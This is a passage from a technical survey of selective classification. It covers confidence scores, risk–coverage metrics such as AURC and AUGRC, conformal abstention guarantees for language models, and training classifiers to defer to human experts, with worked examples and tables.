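For example, if a model is 80% accurate and an input is three times as common among its right answers as among its wrong ones, the odds that its answer is right are $3\times4=12$ to 1, or a 92% chance. The factor of 4 comes from the model's overall accuracy and is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by $p$. The lemma is useful because it suggests new ways to estimate that ranking.

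One of Heng and Soh's estimates uses the network's features, the numbers that its later layers compute for each input. They sort labeled training images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For a new image, they measure the average log-distance to its nearest neighbors in each group, typically 25 to 50. The score is the average for the misclassified group minus the average for the correctly classified group, so it is high for images that resemble the classifier's past successes more than its past failures. A second version replaces the neighbors with a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each label.

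They also combined these scores with the logit margin, the largest raw output minus the second largest. Liang and colleagues had proposed the margin in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* after finding that softmax scores are sensitive to the scale of the raw outputs. Doubling every raw output doubles every margin, so the ranking of inputs by margin stays the same.

The tests covered three models. CLIP matches images to written descriptions, EVA is an image classifier trained on labeled photographs, and DistilBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained to classify Amazon reviews. The image tests used ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The figures below are selective risks averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

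| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | EVA, ImageNet | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 9.08% | 3.32% | 12.2% |
| Logit margin | 4.83% | 2.33% | 12.4% |
| Nearest-neighbor score | 4.60% | 2.60% | 12.4% |
| Nearest-neighbor score plus margin | 3.98% | 2.31% | 12.0% |

On the image tests, the margin alone (one raw output minus another) accounts for 83% of the combined score's gain with CLIP and nearly all of it with EVA. Heng and Soh did not study calibration, so part of the margin's lead may come from comparing it with badly scaled softmax scores. On the reviews, the margin was slightly worse than softmax, and the best combination they tried reached only 11.9%.

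The neighbor score needs a reasonable supply of labeled images. With 0.1% of ImageNet's labeled images, about one per category, combining it with the margin gave CLIP a figure of 4.81%, almost the same as with the margin alone. With 10% of the labeled images, the figure was 4.17%.

Using a more accurate classifier can matter more than using a better confidence score. EVA classifies 84.3% of ImageNet correctly and CLIP 80.4%. With plain softmax, EVA had a lower average risk than CLIP did with the best score in the table.

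### Where the remaining gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage with the accuracy it would have if it ranked every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With that perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on a share $a$ of all cases would make no errors until coverage exceeded $a$. They trace the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: noise in the labels, a model too limited to learn the best classification, ranking errors, the randomness of a finite sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

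The previous section's example, with five groups of 200 cases whose chances of being right were 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60, helps separate ranking errors from other sources of error. The classifier's overall accuracy is 85.6%, so a perfect ranking would make no errors at 60% coverage. The best achievable score accepts the top three groups and has a selective risk of 4%, because no score can separate the cases within a group that the classifier will get right from those it will get wrong. Those 4 points are noise if nobody could do better from the same inputs, but they come from the model's limits if a stronger classifier could.

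Now suppose the score confuses the 0.92 group with the 0.60 group. The model accepts the wrong 200 cases and the risk rises to 14.7%. The additional 10.7 points are ranking error, and a better score would remove them without changing a single predicted label. (Rabanser and Papernot's formula is an upper limit that measures noise among the cases actually accepted. Here its noise and ranking terms would add up to 25.4 points, more than the whole gap, so nobody should read the terms as shares of a total.)

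Their experiments varied these sources separately. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and on a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a simple one. Accuracy across the range of coverage was lower for images that human labelers disagreed about more.

### Why rescaling doesn't help

Developers often try to improve an abstaining classifier by calibrating it, which usually means passing its confidence scores through a function $\phi$. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, the risk–coverage curve doesn't change, because $\phi(s_1)>\phi(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1>s_2$ and the cases stay in the same order. At 80% coverage, for example, the model accepts the same 80% of cases as before and makes the same errors on them.

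Rescaling still matters to a user who sets the threshold from the penalties for errors and abstentions, because it moves that user to a different point on the same curve. Some calibration methods do harm. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a range with one number, which creates ties that the model can only break at random.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all the raw outputs by a number $T$ before applying softmax. With two labels this can't change the order of the cases. With three or more it can, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining labels share what is left:

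| Image | Raw outputs | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Second | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The second image ranks higher at $T=1$, but the first ranks higher at $T=2$. Such reversals usually make little difference. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap between the actual ranking and a perfect one largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most.

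An ensemble can change how cases rank by confidence because it adds information from other networks. Suppose one network labels two images, each with a confidence of 0.90. Any function of that score alone gives both images the same value. If four other networks also give the first image's label 0.90 but give the second image's label only 0.50, the averages are 0.90 and 0.58, so the ensemble ranks the second image lower.

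### Choosing a method

The softmax baseline is often enough when the user can tolerate a moderate error rate. On SVHN, at a selective risk (the error rate on answered cases) of 2%, the baseline answered 97.6% of cases and the checkpoint method answered 98.5%. If a system with the same coverage at each risk level handled 100,000 cases and each review cost $10, switching to the checkpoint method would save 900 reviews, or $9,000. At a risk of 0.5%, the baseline answered 70.0% and the checkpoint method 88.1%, so switching would save $181,000. Developers should therefore compare methods at the error rate the user needs.

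The logit margin is worth trying first because it requires no extra training and almost no extra computation. With only two labels, such as "normal" and "abnormal", it can't improve on the top softmax probability, which is then a fixed increasing function of the margin. If the developer has saved checkpoints and can't retrain, checkpoint disagreement is the next method to try. An ensemble makes more sense when errors are serious and the budget covers several training runs. If the network needs retraining anyway, self-adaptive training is a reasonable choice because it requires only one network and the developer can rank its answers by the classifier's own outputs.

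Before trying any of this, a developer can test whether there is ranking error to remove. Rabanser and Papernot describe training a second model to predict, from the classifier's features, whether the classifier's answer will be right. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the existing confidence score does, the ranking can be improved. If not, a new score would help little, and the effort is better spent on a stronger classifier or more informative inputs.

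Other failures look different on labeled data:

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Risk barely falls as coverage drops, and a second model can predict the errors | Poor ranking | Logit margin, neighbor score or ensemble |
| Errors cluster where human labelers also disagree | Noise | More information about each case, or an expert who has it |
| A larger network makes far fewer errors at full coverage | Model too limited | The larger network |
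| Risk falls steadily, but answers at 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time | Poor calibration | Rescale the scores or reset the threshold |
| The curve is good on test data and poor in use | Changed data | New labeled cases from the place of use |

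## Measuring what coverage costs in errors

A developer needs only a confidence score and a set of labeled test cases to draw a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model answers ten questions and we rank its answers from most to least confident. The answers at ranks 5, 8 and 10 are wrong.

| Lowest rank accepted | That answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
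| 5 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk is also 0% at 10%, 20% and 30% coverage. Going from 100% to 40% coverage removes all three errors but also gives up three correct answers. Risk can rise as the model abstains more. It goes from 14.3% at 70% coverage to 20% at 50%, because the two answers dropped in between were both right. These bumps in the curve make it harder to choose a threshold with a guarantee, as we try to do later.

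### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually reduce each curve to one number. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. With $n$ cases,

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,$$

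which is the average of the selective risks at every level of coverage. For the ten questions it is 0.128. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the risk to expect if someone picked the coverage at random, with all levels equally likely.

A classifier that makes more errors tends to have a higher AURC, even if it ranks them well. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv therefore subtract the AURC of the best possible ranking, which puts every error last. Here that ranking would put the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, giving an AURC of $(1/8+2/9+3/10)/10=0.065$. Subtracting this leaves an excess AURC (E-AURC) of 0.063.

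Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with *generalized risk*, which divides the errors among accepted answers by the number of all cases, including those on which the model abstains. At 50% coverage the ten questions have a selective risk of 1 in 5 but a generalized risk of 1 in 10. The area under this new curve is

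$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,$$

or 0.100 for the ten questions.

Now compare this model, A, with a model B that makes only two errors, at ranks 3 and 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 5, 8, 10 | 3, 10 |
| Accuracy on all ten | 70% | 80% |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 25% | 12.5% |
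| AURC | 0.128 | 0.153 |
| E-AURC | 0.063 | 0.122 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.090 |

Lower is better for all three areas, so A wins on AURC and B wins on AUGRC. AURC gives more relative weight to confident errors. An error at rank 3 raises the selective risk at 30% coverage by 33 percentage points, but the generalized risk by only 10. An error at rank 1 counts 29 times as much as an error at rank 10 in AURC, compared with 10 times as much in AUGRC.

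AUGRC is also the sum of an accuracy term and a ranking term. Each pair in which a wrong answer ranks above a right one adds $1/n^2$, here 0.01. Model A makes three errors, which would give 0.06 with a perfect ranking, and its four such pairs add 0.04. Model B makes two errors, which would give 0.03, and its six pairs add 0.06. B ranks its answers worse than A but has a lower AUGRC, 0.09 against 0.10, because it makes fewer errors.

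Model B is the better choice for someone who needs answers to 80% of cases, while A is better for someone who will accept answers only on the 40% where the model is most confident.

### What the areas hide

E-AURC still depends on accuracy, although it was meant to isolate the quality of the ranking. A classifier that gets 5% of its cases wrong and assigns confidence at random has an AURC of about 0.05. The best possible AURC at that error rate is about 0.001, so its E-AURC is 0.049. That is lower than model A's 0.063, even though A's ranking is informative and this one is random. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes dividing E-AURC by the value that a random ranking would get. The random ranking then scores 1, model A 0.27 and model B 0.72. Traub and colleagues object that this rescaling keeps AURC's heavy weight on confident errors.

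That weight affects comparisons on real data. Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers abstain score with a score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers was more accurate and better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, yet its AURC was worse. A few of the most confident of the network's 446 errors produced much of the difference. The photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

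I would still not rely on AUGRC alone. A hospital that wants very few errors will work at low coverage, and AUGRC gives that part of the curve little weight. Both areas also include coverage levels that nobody plans to use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that does best at 50% to 70% coverage and worse at 80%, so it has a good area but is the wrong choice for a user who needs 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve. If the user already knows the coverage, the selective risk at that coverage is more useful than any area.

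All these areas also count errors equally unless the developer weights them by seriousness in the loss. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even when one system's errors are more serious.

The left end of a curve is estimated from few cases. With 2,000 test cases, the selective risk at 10% coverage comes from 200 answers. If the true risk there is 1%, there is a 13% chance that all 200 are right and the measured risk is zero. The zero at 40% coverage in the ten-question example is far weaker evidence of low risk, since a model that is wrong 30% of the time gets four answers in a row right about a quarter of the time.

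### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a procedure that accounts for this kind of luck. The user sets a maximum selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and supplies labeled cases that the network didn't train on.

Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ of those cases and $e$ of the answers are wrong. The procedure looks for the error rate $b$ at which seeing $e$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

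$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

If there are no errors, this simplifies to $(1-b)^m=\delta$, so $b=1-\delta^{1/m}$. With 300 accepted cases and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/300}=0.99\%$. If the true risk were 1%, 300 correct answers in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time. Three errors in 300, an observed rate of 1%, would give a bound of 2.6%.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries many and keeps the best has more chances to be misled, so the full procedure divides $\delta$ among its attempts:

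1. Sort the labeled cases by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Compute the bound for the accepted cases, using $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2$ of the number of labeled cases, rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the maximum risk, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. After $k$ rounds of halving the remaining range, return the last threshold and its bound.

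With 1,000 labeled cases, $k$ is 10 and each attempt gets $\delta=0.005$. If the model answers 300 cases with no errors, the bound on its error rate is 1.75%. The developer would need 528 correct answers with no errors to get the bound below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with $\delta=0.001$ and softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, where the network misclassified 6.5% of all images, limiting the risk to 1% reduced coverage to 79%. Harder datasets required many more abstentions. The ImageNet column below is for ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time.

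| Maximum selective risk | Coverage, CIFAR-100 | Coverage, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 2% | 21.3% | 25.9% |

On ImageNet, lowering the risk limit from 10% to 5% reduced coverage by 16 percentage points, and lowering it further to 2% reduced coverage by another 23. The measured risk on separate test images was below the computed bound in every reported run.

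But the halving search assumes that a higher threshold means a lower risk, and the ten-question curve shows that this can be false. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the search may therefore miss its target. The user can catch this by checking the returned bound. The proof also assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance, although the search picks later thresholds after seeing earlier errors.

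A simpler method avoids both problems. The developer fixes, say, 20 thresholds before looking at the labels, computes every bound with $\delta/20$, and uses the threshold with the highest coverage among those that pass. With $\delta=0.05$, a threshold that accepts 300 cases without an error has an error bound of 2.0%.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Conformal methods use labeled calibration cases to set a threshold. They assume that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. They need no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data.

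Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They assign a loss of 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. Given $n$ calibration questions and a target $\alpha$, they choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers above the threshold}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The added 1 treats the new question as though the model will get it wrong. Since the new question is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ questions, its chance of producing a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$. The argument also depends on the loss never rising as the threshold rises, which is true here because abstaining more can't create a wrong answer.

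With 999 calibration questions and $\alpha=5\%$, the rule allows 49 wrong answers. This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the generalized risk. If the model answers only 400 of the 999 and gets 49 wrong, its selective risk is about 12%. A user who takes "5% hallucination rate" to mean "5% of the answers I see are wrong" would then underestimate the error rate by more than half.

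The method also needs a confidence score that suits free text. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took the model's main answer, sampled ten more, and asked the model how many of them matched the main one. They tested Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With $\alpha=10\%$ and 3,200 calibration questions, the model abstained on 12% of questions using the expected number of matches and on 22% using the log-probability of its answer. Either way, it answered about 8% of all questions wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

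A small calibration set can reduce coverage. With 15 calibration questions and a 10% error target, the rule allows no errors on the calibration set, and the model abstained on about half of the questions.

Grading is another source of error. On Temporal Sequences, a language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and found four mistakes. They calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, which is a large gap when the target is 10%.

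### Limiting the errors among the answers given

Most users care about selective risk, but the conformal rule above doesn't extend to it. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss can rise as the threshold rises. His solution depends on stability, measured by how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is added or removed. If the threshold moves past only a few other cases, the calibration results hold for new cases with a small allowance for error.

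Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this allowance has to be divided by coverage, so it grows as the model answers fewer questions. At 30% coverage, an allowance of 0.9 points becomes 3 points, and the guaranteed limit for a 10% target is 13%.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in Linear Expectation Constraints, a method published earlier in 2026. The method tries every threshold and keeps the loosest one for which (errors + 1) divided by accepted answers is at most the target error rate $\alpha$. This can select a threshold that passed by luck, and they constructed an exact example in which the true error rate exceeds $\alpha$.

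Wang and colleagues' correction starts from a safe threshold, certified on separate data, and searches only a short distance beyond it. Suppose the safe threshold accepts 500 of 1,000 questions with a 4% error rate, and the target is 10%. The model makes 20 errors and is allowed 50, so it has 30 to spare. Each further wrong answer adds one error but also raises the number allowed by 0.1, so it uses up 0.9 of a spare error. The search can therefore accept 33 more questions even if the model gets them all wrong, which raises coverage from 50% to at most about 53%. They found useful gains on three question-answering datasets, but the method was conservative when the safe threshold left few errors to spare.

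Other recent work changes the guarantee or the setting. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN as computing upper confidence bounds on the error rate among answers, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, handle harms measured on a continuous scale. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives separate guarantees on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of its answers were correct, the highest share among the methods compared.

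*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) replaces the fixed calibration set with a system that keeps adjusting as questions arrive, even if an adversary chooses the feedback. The guarantee is therefore looser. The total excess over the target should grow more slowly than the number of questions, which allows for poor results early on.

Whatever the calibration method, a model's error rate limits how rarely it can abstain while meeting a risk limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum abstention rate. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and its selective risk, the error rate on the cases it answers, must be at most $\alpha$, it must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of cases, even if it abstains only on errors. On a test of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error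 rate of 24%, so a 10% limit requires it to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42% and must abstain on at least 35.6%. Both figures are higher if the model ranks cases imperfectly by how likely they are to be errors.

### What the guarantees cover

The methods limit different quantities, and "5% error, guaranteed" can mean any of these:

| Method | What stays below the limit | In what sense |
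|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Wrong answers as a share of answers | For the chosen threshold, with probability $1-\delta$ over the labeled sample |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, basic rule | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | On average over calibration sets and new questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Expected wrong answers divided by expected answers | On average over final calibration sets and new questions, provided the safe threshold's certificate holds, which has probability $1-\delta$ |

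A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets may not hold for the one set a developer has drawn. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions of their rule with guarantees that hold with high probability for that particular set. In their experiments, the versions designed for right-or-wrong losses performed almost the same as the basic rule, so a developer with a few thousand calibration questions loses little performance by using one.

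None of these methods limits the risk of a single answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, exactly meeting a 5% limit. If 900 of the questions were routine, with 18 errors, and 100 were about rare diseases, with 32 errors, the error rate on rare diseases is 32%. If rare diseases later make up half of the answered questions, the overall error rate rises to 17%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed. The calibration cases and the new ones are then no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, observes that violations of exchangeability are common and hard to foresee.

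Schmaltz also warns that the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction may not hold for the cases a model accepts. The method gives each case a set of possible labels, and the set contains the right label in, say, 95% of all cases. If the model accepts only the cases where the set has a single label, fewer than 95% of those may be right. If 400 of 1,000 cases have a single label, all 50 misses could be among them, and the error rate on the accepted cases would be 12.5%.

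## Training a model to hand cases to an expert

The guarantees in the previous section cover only the cases that a model answers. In learning to defer, the expert's mistakes on the remaining cases count too. Let $g(x)=1$ when the model answers case $x$ and 0 when it defers, let $f(x)$ be the model's label, and let $M$ be the expert's. The *system loss* is the share of all cases that end in a wrong decision, whoever made it:

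$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\neq Y\}+(1-g(X))\,\mathbf 1\{M\neq Y\}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The best rule follows from looking at one input at a time. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that the true label is $k$, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that the expert is right on inputs like $x$. If the model answers, it should give the most likely label, and its expected loss is $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$. If it defers, the expected loss is $1-a(x)$. The model should therefore defer when

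$$a(x)\;\ge\;\max_k \eta_k(x).$$

This is Chow's rule with the fixed penalty $c$ replaced by the expert's chance of error on that input. If each deferral also carries a penalty, the expert's chance of error has to be lower than the model's by at least that penalty.

For the three X-rays in the first section, A, B and C, the model's chances of being right were 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90, and the radiologist's were 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99, so the rule defers A and C. Across the three images, the model alone would make 0.70 errors on average, the radiologist alone 0.46, and the two together 0.36. With a fee of 0.1 for deferring, the model would keep C, because the radiologist's chance of being right is only 0.09 higher.

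The rule still works when the expert knows things that the input doesn't show, because $a(x)$ averages over everyone whose image looks like $x$. The model only has to learn on which kinds of image the expert tends to be right. For this it needs training cases that include the expert's answer as well as the true label. (The rule also assumes that experts do as well on deferred cases as they did in those records.)

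### Deferral as an extra label

Nobody can minimize the system loss directly by small adjustments to a network, for the same reason that nobody can do so with an error count. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a surrogate that treats "defer" as one more label. The network has an output for each of the $K$ labels and one for deferring. Call their values after softmax $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $s$. On a training case with true label $y$, the loss is

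$$-\log p_y-\mathbf 1\{M=y\}\log s .$$

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the expert was wrong, and it also rewards deferring when the expert was right. After training, the model defers if $s$ is at least as large as every $p_k$.

To see why the loss is consistent, average it over the cases that share an input $x$:

$$-\sum_k \eta_k\log p_k-a\log s .$$

A sum of this form, with outputs that must add up to 1, is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to $1+a$, so at the minimum $p_k=\eta_k/(1+a)$ and $s=a/(1+a)$.

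Suppose the two labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80% of the time.

| Output | Weight | Value at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First label | 0.7 | 0.7/1.8 = 0.389 |
| Second label | 0.3 | 0.3/1.8 = 0.167 |
| Defer | 0.8 | 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 |

The largest output is "defer", which is the right decision because 0.8 is more than 0.7. Dividing everything by 1.8 doesn't change the order. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the model would answer.

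A fee for deferring makes training harder. In the general version of the loss, each output's weight is the highest cost among the available decisions minus the cost of that output. When the expert is wrong and the fee is $c$, deferring costs $1+c$ and a wrong label costs only 1, so every wrong label gets a weight of $c$. If the fee is 0.2 and the expert is right 20% of the time, the fee adds an average of 0.16 to each label's weight. A top label with probability 0.7 would have 70% of the total label weight without the fee, but with it has 33% when there are ten labels and 5% when there are 100. The top label still has the largest weight, so the loss remains consistent, but a real network can more easily confuse it with another label. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes two fixes from earlier work, one that corrects the estimates after training and one that removes the unwanted term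 during training.

### Why comparing two confidence estimates can fail

A simpler way to follow the best rule is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer whenever the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's. With unlimited data and unrestricted models, this also gives the best decisions. Mozannar and Sontag used an example with two groups of cases to show how it can fail when the classifier is limited.

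To put numbers on their example, suppose 60% of cases belong to a majority group in which the expert is always right, partly because of information the model lacks. No straight line separates the labels in this group. In the minority group, the expert is right half the time, and a straight line separates the labels perfectly. A classifier limited to a single straight line has to compromise between the groups and might get a quarter of the cases in each group wrong.

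Both confidence estimates can then be accurate. The system defers the majority group, where the expert is 100% accurate and the classifier 75%, and keeps the minority group, where the classifier is 75% accurate and the expert 50%. It makes errors on 10% of all cases. If the classifier had ignored the majority group and fitted its line to the minority group, the system would have made no errors. Improving the comparison would not correct this, because the fault is in the classifier, which used its limited capacity on cases that the system would defer.

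Mozannar and Sontag tested this using linear models on 200 randomly generated datasets of the same general kind, each with 1,000 training cases. They multiplied the term $-\log p_y$ in their loss by a weight $w$ on cases the expert gets right. With $w=0$, the loss did not train the model to predict the labels of those cases. This model beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.1, and matched a system that was given the groups in advance. With $w=1$, which gives the original loss, the model did no better than the comparison of confidences.

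This is awkward because the loss is consistent only when $w=1$. Suppose the top label has probability 0.7, the expert is right 60% of the time whatever the label, and $w=0.5$. The top label's weight falls to $0.7\times(1-0.6\times0.5)=0.49$, which is less than the expert's 0.6, so the model defers to an expert who is more likely to be wrong than it is.

### Results on images, tweets and X-rays

The extra-label loss usually beat the comparison of confidences on real datasets, though often by a small margin. Mozannar and Sontag first used CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on some of the ten categories and guessed on the rest. Their method was more accurate by 1.0 percentage point, averaged over experts of different strength. The advantage was larger when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five categories, the system was right 70.1% of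 the time using their method and 62.3% using the comparison of confidences, which requires training two networks. On CIFAR-100, the average gain was 1.6 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 categories.

They also simulated a typical human annotator by drawing from the real labels in CIFAR-10H. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time. Only 5,000 training images had annotator labels. To use the 50,000 others, the researchers tried predicting which ones the annotator would get wrong and, separately, training on them before learning to defer.

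| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label, predicted annotator errors | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Extra label, learned afterwards | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Comparing confidences | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The most accurate system made 12 fewer errors per 1,000 images than the comparison of confidences, but it sent the annotator 278 more images, or about 23 for each error avoided. Someone who would accept at most ten extra reviews to prevent an error should prefer the comparison of confidences, at least at these thresholds.

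The hate speech experiment used 24,783 tweets that people had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. The simulated expert's accuracy depended on whether the tweet appeared to be in African-American English. When the expert was worse on those tweets, the extra-label system was right 92.9% of the time and the confidence comparison 92.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Deferring could also make the treatment of the two groups of tweets more unequal. The gap between the groups in the rate at which acceptable tweets were flagged was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert equally accurate on both groups, but 0.45 when the two were combined by comparing confidences. A rejector can widen the gap because it chooses which tweets the classifier decides and which the expert decides. The extra-label loss did not reduce the gap significantly.

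The X-ray test covered five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest images. The researchers measured how well the whole system ranked images with a condition above images without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and took each method's best result across coverage levels. One simulated expert was always right on images showing a support device, on the theory that the expert would know such a patient's history, and right 70% of the time on the others. With this expert, the extra-label loss beat the comparison by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition. With an expert who was right 70% of the time on every image, the gain was at most 0.010. The best rule would lead us to expect this, since a rejector has nothing to learn about an expert who is equally accurate on all images.

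### Recovering the expert's accuracy

A hospital may want to know how likely the radiologist is to be right, for instance to decide whether a deferred case needs two readers. With the extra-label loss, $s=a/(1+a)$ at the minimum, so the estimate of the expert's accuracy is

$$a=\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

In the worked case, $0.444/0.556=0.8$, which is the correct value. A perfect expert should produce an $s$ of exactly 0.5, but softmax lets $s$ take any value up to 1, and any value above 0.5 gives an impossible estimate. For example, $s=0.6$ implies that the expert is right 150% of the time.

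Verma and Nalisnick found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that real networks often exceed this limit. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. The proof of consistency still holds, because it describes the minimum of the loss, and training on finite data stops somewhere else. Using $s$ itself as the estimate was much worse. In one test with a useful expert, it was off by 37 percentage points on average.

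Their repair gives every output its own yes-or-no question: "Is the label 1?", "Is the label 2?", and so on, and finally "Is the expert right?" Each raw output $z$ becomes a probability by itself, through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\varphi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the *one-versus-all* loss is

$$\varphi(z_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\varphi(-z_k)+\begin{cases}\varphi(z_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if the expert is right}\\ \varphi(-z_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if the expert is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

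In the worked case, the three probabilities at the minimum are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. They need no conversion, and no estimate can exceed 1. The loss is also consistent.

On CIFAR-10, the expert's predicted and actual accuracy differed by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the extra-label loss with its estimates capped at 1. Verma and Nalisnick also tested 10,015 images of skin lesions, using an "expert" network that had patient details the classifier lacked. The predicted error rates were again much closer to the true ones. System accuracy on the lesions, tweets and galaxy photographs was about as good as with the extra-label loss, or better. One drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, so a network can assign 0.8 to one label and 0.6 to another. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method might do worse with scarce data or very uneven classes.

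*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the flaw came from the loss rather than from softmax. The loss treats deferring as if it were another label, but the expert's chance of being right doesn't have to sum to 1 with the label probabilities. Cao and colleagues kept softmax for the labels and computed the expert's accuracy differently, which gives valid probability estimates for both.

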